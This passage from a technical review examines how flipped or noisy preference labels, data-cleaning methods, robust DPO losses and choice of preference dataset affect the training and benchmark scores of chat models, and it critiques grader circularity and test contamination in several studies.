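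### Effects on the trained chat model

Flipped labels do more visible damage when chat models are compared directly. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained models with DPO on partly flipped data and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. The models trained on flipped data had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean the flips did no harm.

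*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found a smaller effect from flipping labels on Plasma Plan, a planning task. The SFT model won 47.7% of comparisons against answers from Google's PaLM 2-L. DPO raised this to 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped and to 79.6% with 30% flipped.

The choice of opponent explains part of the difference. A model trained on the original labels is an evenly matched opponent, so a small drop in quality leads to many more losses. A model that beats a weaker opponent 80% of the time can get somewhat worse and still win most comparisons. When the win rates are converted into Bradley-Terry reward gaps, raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowers the gap by about 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, although the judges may not use the same scale. DPO can evidently learn a good deal when 30% of the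 labels are wrong, but less than it would from the original labels.

### Thirteen methods of cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested whether removing the wrong labels already in a dataset has the opposite effect. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 automatic cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each method and dataset, they trained Llama 3 8B with SFT on the remaining chosen answers and then with DPO on the remaining pairs.

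Two of the methods use GPT-4o as a judge and flag a pair if the rejected answer gets the higher score. Two others train eight models on the dataset itself and flag the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Four use six public reward models and flag a pair if all six, or more than half, score the rejected answer higher. Each flagging rule has one version that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels.

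The remaining five methods use rules of thumb about data quality. Two of them use a model that tags the topics and tasks in each prompt. The developer keeps only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags under one rule, or with the most varied tags under the other. The other three rules compare how predictable an answer is with and without its prompt. If the prompt doesn't make the answer more predictable, the answer may have little to do with the prompt.

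The table shows the average reward a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers. The first row gives the score without cleaning, and the other rows give the change from that score.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average reward) | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.61 | −0.85 |
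| GPT-4o judge, flip | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.57 | −1.21 |
| Reward gap, remove | +0.33 | −0.22 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Reward gap, flip | −0.75 | +0.01 | −0.19 | −1.30 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | +0.28 | −0.06 | −3.05 | −1.30 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | +0.84 | −0.09 | −3.12 | −1.14 |
| Committee majority, remove | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Committee majority, flip | +1.01 | −0.08 | −3.14 | −1.05 |
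| Prompts with most tags | +0.72 | −0.11 | +0.72 | +0.01 |
| Prompts with varied tags | +0.77 | −0.20 | +0.86 | +0.17 |
| Predictability of chosen answer, remove | −2.03 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Predictability gap, remove | −0.18 | −0.12 | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| Predictability gap, flip | −0.67 | −0.04 | −1.09 | −1.01 |

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 cases. Removing the pairs that a committee majority opposed was the only cleaning method that helped on all four datasets. In tests with DPO and seven other training algorithms, it also raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm.

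Whether cleaning helped depended more on the dataset than on the model. Across five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the reward for all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. Nvidia had already filtered HelpSteer2 heavily, so there may have been less left to clean.

Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HelpSteer2 by reward gap, the average rewards were 5.66, 6.53, 6.40 and 6.54. The jump of 0.87 between 10% and 20% is hard to explain by label quality alone. The committee's gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are larger than that jump, but its gain on HelpSteer2 is only 0.33.

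The results for HH-RLHF also show that cleaning a dataset can improve a model for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. The tagging methods don't check labels and keep fewer than 4% of that dataset's pairs, yet they raised the reward by more than 0.7. Most of HH-RLHF may be redundant, or training on all of it may change the model too much. Removing pairs also changes the examples used for SFT, so part of the gain could come from better example answers. To isolate the effect of the labels, the benchmark would need one control that removes the same number of pairs at random and another that keeps SFT the same.

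### Why removing pairs worked better than flipping them

Removing flagged labels led to a higher reward than flipping them in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. One reason is that flipping also makes correct labels wrong, so it does more good than harm only if most flagged labels are mistakes. In Google's audit of HH-RLHF, Gemini confirmed an error in about a third of the flagged records, so flipping them all would have left about two-thirds wrong.

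Flipping the label also cannot make a pair useful for training if both answers are bad or the prompt is poor. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels most of the committee had disagreed with. Many of the prompts were only greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions that gave no product information, and the models had answered them with generic or invented text.

Their explanation of the committee's advantage over GPT-4o is less convincing. They argue that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o picks one more or less at random and so keeps about half of these pairs, whereas the committee's votes are mixed and it removes more of them. But the majority rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models oppose the label. If each model chose at random, that would happen 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. The committee must have some other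 advantage, such as better judgement or preferences closer to the grader's.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are even harder to explain. The majority rule removes every pair that all six models oppose, plus others that only a majority oppose. Yet removing just the unanimously opposed pairs cut the average reward by about half, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Wrong labels alone cannot easily explain this, and without repeated runs it is unclear how much of the difference is stable.

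### Cleaning and grading with similar models

If the tool that cleans a dataset has the same biases as the one that grades the trained model, cleaning can raise the grade without improving the answers. For example, many reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. A committee of them would remove pairs in which annotators had preferred a cautious answer, the chat model would learn to sound more certain, and a similar reward model would give it a higher score.

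PrefCleanBench has this problem with two of its methods. GPT-4o cleaned the data for them, then compared all the trained models on 200 test prompts, using the same instructions for both tasks. This gave those two methods no obvious advantage. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on data from which GPT-4o had removed pairs won or tied only 49% of comparisons with the model trained on uncleaned data, against 70.5% for the committee-majority method.

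These win-or-tie rates are a poor test of whether cleaning helped. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58%, even though ten of them lowered the average reward. Because ties count as successes, a model would score well above 50% against an equally good one if GPT-4o often rated their answers the same.

A more worrying problem is that the reward model that graded the answers was not independent of the committee, even though it had no vote. According to its model card on Hugging Face, its developers built it from a Skywork reward model and trained it further on HelpSteer2. The committee included another Skywork reward model, and HelpSteer2 was one of the datasets being cleaned.

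Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two other reward models, OffsetBias and QRM. OffsetBias, which is not closely related to any committee member, favoured the committee majority on all four datasets, so the gains are less likely to be entirely circular. But QRM, which is closely related to a committee member, rated none of the 13 cleaned versions of UltraFeedback above the original. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of humans on 50 HH-RLHF examples and report high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a grader for one method on one dataset, but the sample is too small to detect a modest bias.

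A developer can avoid the overlap by using disagreements between annotators to clean the data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated each MultiPref annotator's reliability from how well their labels matched the other annotators' labels. They used these estimates to infer the most likely label for each pair, discarded likely ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%.

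After DPO, the new method modestly raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses graded by an LLM judge, from 43.7% with ordinary vote-counting to 46.6%. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence achieved 45.2%, about half of the gain. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the new method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so an annotator with consistent minority tastes can look unreliable.

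### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of cleaning the data, a developer can change the training loss to allow for errors. In robust DPO (rDPO), Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random. If $L(w,l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and $L(l,w)$ the loss for the reverse, the new loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

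Suppose the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 80%. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the rDPO losses are −0.82 and 2.65. Since 70% of labels are right, their average is $0.7 \times (-0.82) + 0.3 \times 2.65 \approx 0.22$, the same loss that correct labels would have given. Without the correction, the average would be 0.64. The correction removes the effect of flips on average, but individual losses vary more, and it cannot identify which labels are wrong.

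Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO was more robust than DPO to added label flips on film reviews and HH-RLHF. But in PrefCleanBench, where Yeh and Li trained on four datasets as published, rDPO's average reward was lower than DPO's on all of them, including 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. A badly chosen value of $\varepsilon$, the flip rate given to rDPO, could be responsible. Another possible reason is that rDPO assumes the same error rate for every kind of pair, while the rate of natural errors varies between kinds.

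Newer methods try to identify which labels to trust. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) judges each label by the model's own implied reward gap for that pair, compared with the average for other pairs. If the gap supports the label, training proceeds as usual. If the gap clearly contradicts the label, the method largely reverses the direction of training. If the gap is near the average, the method discourages a strong preference either way. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the gaps mean little until the model has learned something.

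A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way with 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped still beat one trained by DPO on the original labels in 61.9% of comparisons. The test had only 80 prompts, so the margin of error is about 11 points. Luo and colleagues estimate a weight for each label, which can range from trusting it fully to reversing it completely. Their method won between 53% and 55% of comparisons against DPO on the original labels, whether they had flipped 10% or 30% of the labels.

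A method that only undid the added flips could at best match DPO on the original labels. Both methods did better, so they must have changed something else too. They may have corrected errors in the original labels, or strengthened preferences the model had already learned, including shortcuts. For example, if a model has learned to favour long answers, a correct label favouring a short one looks like a mistake.

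Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably identify flipped labels from one label per pair when the two answers have similar rewards. Even a method that knew the true reward gap $d$, and started from even odds that a label was flipped, would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a pair on which 80% of people agree, the error rate would be 20%, because a label for the less popular answer may be flipped or may come from one of the 20% who prefer that answer.

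Cho and colleagues checked whether their method merely confirmed the model's own judgments. With 20% of labels flipped, the method rated a flipped pair as more suspicious than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It therefore detects real flips, but makes many mistakes.

The size of the benefit also depends on the grader. Both teams mainly used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback without added flips, Cho and colleagues' method had a 76.9% win rate over DPO on the 80 Vicuna prompts when Skywork graded the answers, but 61.3% when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate fell from 61.4% to 56.8%, although Claude judged only 200 prompts. With Claude as the grader, the method's lead over an even 50% shrank by more than half on Vicuna and by about 40% on AlpacaEval 2.

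### Correcting AI labels with a few human judgements

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people about only the labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The labels that this reward model most strongly contradicts are probably clear mistakes, so the method flips them automatically and sends the next most doubtful pairs to human annotators. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels that seemed most reliable. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the entire dataset.

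On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the data raised reward accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels for randomly chosen pairs helped far less. The reward model could not correct the AI labeller's errors on its own. In a separate run that started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, and used no human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds.

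Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts. They chose a judge from another company because GPT-4o had supplied the original labels.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
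| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

No new annotators took part in the experiment, so it does not show that 6% of the usual human effort is enough. The researchers instead took each "human" label from an existing dataset that they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all of the original human labels, then flipped the labels that contradicted its predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR). These edited labels served as the correct answers in every experiment. The "human" corrections therefore depended on a model trained on every human label, and they followed a pattern that a reward model could learn easily. Real annotators would make mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that the method sends them.

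The last two rows are also a separate test of flipping labels. Flipping a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels raised the win rate over the SFT model from 51.0% to 55.7%. In PrefCleanBench, a similar method lowered the average reward on the same dataset from 6.00 to 5.25. The two experiments used different chat models, graders and rules for choosing which labels to flip, and neither varied these one at a time.

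## Experiments that train the same model on different datasets

To test whether a preference dataset is worth using, researchers train copies of one SFT model on different preference datasets, using the same method and settings, and compare each copy with the original model. Experiments that only change the labels in a dataset cannot show whether training on that dataset was worthwhile.

### Tulu 2 trained on 14 sets of preferences

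Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of this kind in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train the SFT version of Tulu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, on 14 sets of preference pairs. Two of the sets are versions of UltraFeedback, one ranking the answers by GPT-4's overall score and the other by the average of its four separate ratings.

The researchers then ran 11 benchmarks in six categories. MMLU measures factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA is the only test of truthfulness. GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard test reasoning, and two sets of programming problems test coding. The safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, whose prompts are designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups. The instruction-following score combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, which checks requirements that a program can verify, such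 as a minimum number of words. The overall average gives each category equal weight. The table shows nine of the 14 sets.

| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Coding | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average rating | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 46.5 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
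| Nectar | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2, a successor to SHP | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 45.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 release | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

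Truthfulness and instruction following account for about 85% of UltraFeedback's gain. The better version of UltraFeedback added a total of 25.2 points across the six categories, 12.7 of them in truthfulness and 8.6 in instruction following. Reasoning rose by 3.1 points, coding by 0.8 and safety by 0.1. Factual knowledge stayed within a point of its starting score on every dataset.

HH-RLHF's gain is narrower still. Truthfulness rose by 9.0 points, while the other five categories lost 1.5 points in total. Without TruthfulQA, the average would have fallen from 56.9 to 56.6. The models trained on SHP-2 and StackExchange each lost about a point on the same five categories, while the one trained on UltraFeedback gained 2.5. For HH-RLHF and the two forum datasets, training therefore appears to help only when TruthfulQA is included in the average.

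Part of UltraFeedback's gain in instruction following may come from the grader. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval answers, so a model trained on that dataset learns to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly. In a separate PPO experiment, Ivison and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the weakest penalty they plotted, but GSM8K accuracy had dropped.

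### The safety loss from Chatbot Arena votes

Training on either release of Chatbot Arena votes made the model worse overall, entirely because of lower safety scores and, for the 2024 release, lower coding scores. The 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 and the coding score from 45.1 to 37.7, but the other four categories rose. The 2023 votes raised the average of the five categories other than safety by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for HH-RLHF, which has almost eight times as many pairs.

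Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena voters tend to prefer toxic answers. Another possible explanation is that Arena voters dislike refusals, as Movva and colleagues found. The safety score cannot separate these explanations because it averages ToxiGen, which detects hateful text, with XSTest, on which a model loses points both for complying with dangerous requests and for refusing safe ones.

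Training on the votes in the 2023 release reduced safety less with PPO than with DPO. The PPO model scored 79.4 for safety, and the DPO model scored 67.3. This may be because PPO trains the chat model on its own answers, which were already mostly safe, rather than on the unsafe ones that voters chose. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their DPO runs also made three passes over the data, while their PPO runs made one.

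### Comparisons at equal size

The datasets in the first comparison range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. To compare datasets of equal size, Ivison and colleagues cut three of the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and repeated the DPO training. They also trained models with PPO on the smaller versions.

| Dataset | Truthfulness, DPO, full dataset | Truthfulness, DPO, 60,908 pairs | Average, DPO, 60,908 pairs | Average, PPO, 60,908 pairs |
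|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 69.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 68.2 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 67.4 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 57.3 |

When each dataset was limited to 60,908 pairs, training on StackExchange no longer improved truthfulness, and the improvement from HH-RLHF fell by more than half. Nectar produced its full improvement with a third of its data. The larger datasets may have helped because their examples were more varied or because the model trained for longer. Three passes over 500,000 pairs involve about eight times as many updates as three passes over 60,908. UltraFeedback still did best when the datasets were the same size, so size cannot explain its lead.

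The four datasets rank in the same order with PPO and DPO, and the 2023 Arena votes, which already had fewer pairs, come last with both. The best and worst of these five datasets differ by 6.3 points with either method, while switching from DPO to PPO raises the average by only 0.7 points. In this experiment, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

### Why UltraFeedback did best

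Ivison and colleagues conclude that AI-labelled data works best, especially when the judge rates several qualities of each answer separately. Comparisons of whole datasets are weak evidence for this, because UltraFeedback differs from HH-RLHF in its prompts and answers as well as its labels.

Two closer comparisons show smaller effects. AlpacaFarm, a project for simulating human feedback, released both human and GPT-4 preferences. Training on the human preferences gave an average of 56.2, while training on the GPT-4 preferences, which had twice as many pairs, gave 56.9. The two versions of UltraFeedback differ only in how they combine GPT-4's scores, and averaging the separate ratings raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0. Argilla's earlier comparison of Notus and Zephyr, which tested a similar change to the data, also found little difference.

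The researchers also divided UltraFeedback into subsets of 10,000 prompts each, according to the strength of the models that wrote the answers. The average score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models, 58.1 with answers from middling models, and 57.5 with answers from the weakest. The researchers infer that GPT-4's choice between two answers matters more than how good the answers are, which counts against the idea that the trained model mainly imitates stronger ones.

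The source of the prompts made more difference to particular skills. Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, gave the best instruction-following score (50.3) but lowered safety from 91.8 to 87.5. Prompts from Flan, a collection of language tasks, gave the best truthfulness score (62.4). No single source raised the overall average above 58.9, compared with 61.0 for the full dataset. The full dataset's variety probably helped, but its size may have too, since the largest of these subsets has only a third of its prompts.

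DPO on UltraFeedback also improved a newer model, though by less. After SFT on the same data as Tulu 2, Llama 3 8B gained 12.2 points in truthfulness and 7.8 in instruction following from DPO, but lost 2.4 in reasoning. Its average rose by 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the Llama 2 model.

### Five datasets on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared five datasets on more recent models. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the SFT data from *Tulu 3*, then used DPO with identical settings to train a separate copy of each model on each dataset. Two of the datasets have not been discussed above. ORPO, named after a training method, is a mixture of high-scoring pairs from several open datasets. Code-Preference-Pairs matches working code with versions that contain deliberately inserted bugs. The averages in the table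 cover 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Training data | Approximate size | Llama average | Qwen average | Llama on TruthfulQA | Llama on IFEval | Llama on HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 | 46.84 | 72.45 | 57.93 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 273,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 | 56.78 | 80.35 | 67.24 |
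| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 | 52.26 | 71.65 | 64.63 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.39 | 58.39 | 50.26 | 71.59 | 61.59 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 | 47.43 | 73.93 | 59.15 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 56.15 | 69.90 | 70.68 |

All five datasets raised both averages, but the gains for Llama ranged from 3.87 points with the Tulu 3 mixture to 0.07 with the code pairs. Four tests, TruthfulQA, IFEval, HumanEval and MATH, accounted for 70% of the Tulu 3 mixture's gain on Llama. UltraFeedback's gain in the earlier study also came mostly from a few tests.

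Some of these gains follow from what the datasets contain. The Tulu 3 mixture includes pairs in which the rejected answer ignores one of the prompt's constraints, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys constraints. The mixture raised Llama's IFEval score by 7.9 points. UltraFeedback lowered the same score by 0.9 points, although it raised Qwen's by 7.7.

Large gains and losses can also offset each other in an average. The code pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score by 12.8 points but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 9.9. Qwen gained almost as much on HumanEval without losing anything on ARC-Challenge.

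HelpSteer2 may have done poorly partly because the researchers formed pairs from the mean of each answer's grades, apparently including those for complexity and verbosity, which do not measure quality. Ivison and colleagues had left verbosity out when they made pairs from the first HelpSteer.

### Agreement with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with the reward model FsfairX. In the four datasets other than the code pairs, its ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, the two responses in a pair mostly received nearly equal scores, which suggests many near-ties.

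The paper calls this reward model independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP. The Tulu 3 mixture also contains UltraFeedback data, so the reward model had been trained on many of the preferences it was used to check. Its agreement with a label is therefore not independent confirmation. A label it disagrees with may still be correct.

Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores still improved results by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations of dataset and model. This is more consistent than in PrefCleanBench, where cleaning raised the average reward in fewer than half the cases. The grading is also less circular, because most of the 14 benchmarks have fixed answers or run the model's code, whereas PrefCleanBench relied on a reward model. However, the experiments did not include a control that removed the same number of pairs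 at random.

### Building UltraMix

The researchers then combined the five datasets into a smaller one, UltraMix. Llama 3.3 70B rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and identified the type of task, while FsfairX scored the answers. They built the mixture in five steps:

1. They kept pairs with a prompt rated good or excellent, a difficulty above "very easy", and a chosen answer that FsfairX scored higher than the rejected one.
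2. Within each dataset, they dropped the pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest 25% of scores. For the code pairs, they kept only the top 20%.
3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left about 170,000 pairs.
4. They added about 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding.
5. They added about 3,000 pairs that asked for information or reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality if the chosen answer scored well.

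The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tulu 3 mixture, and 81% of them come from that mixture. Llama averaged 56.04 when trained on the final dataset and 53.96 when trained on the Tulu 3 mixture. Qwen averaged 62.05 and 59.56, respectively. Six other open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher with the final dataset. Training Llama on it took about 8 hours instead of 11.

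These gains probably overstate the improvement on new tasks. Djuhera and colleagues tested the first version of UltraMix, found that it trailed the Tulu 3 mixture in coding and instruction following, and added data to fix this. They then reported results on the same 14 benchmarks. Results from six more models show that the recipe works beyond Llama and Qwen, but they don't show whether it improves performance on other tasks.

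It is also unclear which steps mattered. The researchers credit the last 3,000 pairs with raising Llama's average by 0.68 points. But judging by the published composition, they also added about 12,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 mixture in this step and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback, perhaps because they removed duplicates again.

The paper concludes that no single filter beats the Tulu 3 mixture, but another of its experiments contradicts this. A version of UltraMix that used only the reward-model filter averaged 51.74 on Llama, below the unfiltered Tulu 3 mixture. Applying the same filter to the Tulu 3 mixture alone raised the average to 54.94, above the 54.16 of the first UltraMix. For Qwen, the filtered Tulu 3 mixture and the first UltraMix both averaged 60.48. Much of the initial improvement may therefore have come from dropping doubtful pairs from one good dataset, and little from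 adding the other four.

Some of the paper's scores are also unreliable. For the six extra models, the ORPO and UltraFeedback scores are swapped between the summary and the detailed results, so we can't tell from them which of the two is better. A mixture that supposedly used a different filter has exactly the same scores as the first UltraMix on all 14 benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen.

### Training length, settings and chance

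Using the same training settings for every dataset can favour some over others. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues used the settings from *Tulu 3*, whose developers had tuned them for the winning mixture. The smaller datasets might have done better with a different learning rate or more passes over the data.

The number of updates also differed, because each run made one pass over its data with 128 pairs per update. HelpSteer2 provided about 80 updates and the Tulu 3 mixture about 2,130. HelpSteer2's gain may be small because the model learns little from its pairs or because training ended too soon. Training on 10,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 mixture, or for many more passes over HelpSteer2, would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report neither test.

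The best time to stop training depends on the skill being measured, even with a single dataset. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best model with PPO for three passes over the UltraFeedback prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass and its GSM8K score after one. A ranking of datasets could therefore change with the length of training or the choice of benchmarks.

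Neither study reports repeated runs with different random seeds for each dataset. One PPO setup appears twice in the paper by Ivison and colleagues, with averages of 62.2 and 61.7, so a difference of half a point may be due to chance. Five of their 14 datasets changed the model's average by no more than half a point. Scores on single benchmarks vary more. For example, UltraMix's 1.8-point lead over the Tulu 3 mixture on HumanEval amounts to about three of the test's 164 problems.

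UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain in the first study and the safety losses from Arena votes are much larger than that half-point difference, so they are harder to attribute to chance. In the second study, the Tulu 3 mixture beat the other four original datasets on all eight models, which would be unlikely if the datasets were equally good.

Benchmarks can also reward the format of an answer. On GSM8K, Ivison and colleagues' scoring program takes the last number in the response as the answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, it takes the word after "So the answer is", and if that phrase is missing, it treats the whole response as the answer. A model can score higher by learning to end its answers in the expected way, without reasoning any better. The 14 benchmarks in the second study don't include a safety test or ratings of conversations, so they would probably have missed the damage from Chatbot Arena votes.

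### TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback

TruthfulQA accounts for much of the reported improvement, so UltraFeedback's prompts need to be checked for TruthfulQA questions. Cui and colleagues searched for overlap only with AlpacaEval and the test sets of Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. They removed 48 examples and advised others to check UltraFeedback against their own benchmarks before using it.

Ivison and colleagues avoided overlap with TruthfulQA in their main comparison by using Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which they describe as having no TruthfulQA prompts. They also trained a model on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts in the original data. Its truthfulness score was 55.7, slightly below the SFT model's 56.6. This is a weak test of the effect of overlap because it used so few examples, but the main result doesn't depend on it. HH-RLHF, whose prompts came from crowdworkers'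 conversations, also raised the truthfulness score by 9 points.

The 8B version of the Tulu 3 mixture reuses UltraFeedback data without the TruthfulQA questions. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports that this mixture has a 0.61% overlap with TruthfulQA and none with GSM8K or IFEval. Public datasets of real chatbot conversations also often contain benchmark questions, according to *Tulu 3*.

Djuhera and colleagues list TruthfulQA among UltraFeedback's sources but do not describe removing it, so the models they trained on UltraFeedback, and possibly those trained on UltraMix, may have seen TruthfulQA test questions in training. This probably had little effect on the rankings. UltraFeedback raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by only 3.4 points, compared with 9.9 for the Tulu 3 mixture. UltraMix reached 63.3, but the filtered Tulu 3 mixture reached 61.3 with the TruthfulQA questions removed from its UltraFeedback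 data. With TruthfulQA scores excluded, UltraMix still beats the Tulu 3 mixture by 1.7 points on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen.

A higher TruthfulQA score may not mean that a model has learned which popular beliefs are false. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score by 9.3 points, almost as much as the Tulu 3 mixture, but it contains only programming tasks, and its pairs of working and faulty code are unlikely to have taught the model about such beliefs. The same data raised Qwen's score by only 0.5 points.

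Djuhera and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. The score can therefore change if training makes some kinds of text more probable in general. Alex Turner analysed a potential flaw in this version that could inflate scores. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators report that models scored about the same on a corrected version, so the flaw probably doesn't explain the gain from code. Ivison and colleagues had models write their own answers and used two trained classifiers to judge whether each answer was both truthful and informative. Their gains depend on how well the classifiers identify true answers rather than on the multiple-choice format.

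## What preference labels add beyond good example answers

In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tulu 2's average score by 4.2 points over the SFT model. The preference labels may not have caused this gain, because the extra training also gave the model many more updates and trained it on answers from a pool of 17 models, some of them stronger than itself. A model can improve by imitating better answers even if nobody compares them with worse ones.

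When a preference dataset pairs answers from different models, the effect of the labels is hard to separate from the effect of the answers themselves. Judges tend to rate stronger models' answers higher, so the chosen answer often comes from the stronger of the two models. When DPO makes that answer more probable, part of the benefit may come from imitating the stronger model.

### Controls for imitation and extra training

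The simplest control is SFT on the chosen answers alone, with the same prompts and a similar amount of training. If this model performs as well as one trained with DPO, the rejected answers added nothing. This control still uses the labels, because they determine which answers the model imitates. Comparing it with a copy trained on one randomly picked answer from each pair would show how much that selection helped.

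Researchers can also shuffle the labels, so that each answer in a pair has an even chance of counting as chosen. If $m$ is the model's implied reward gap between the two answers, the average DPO loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

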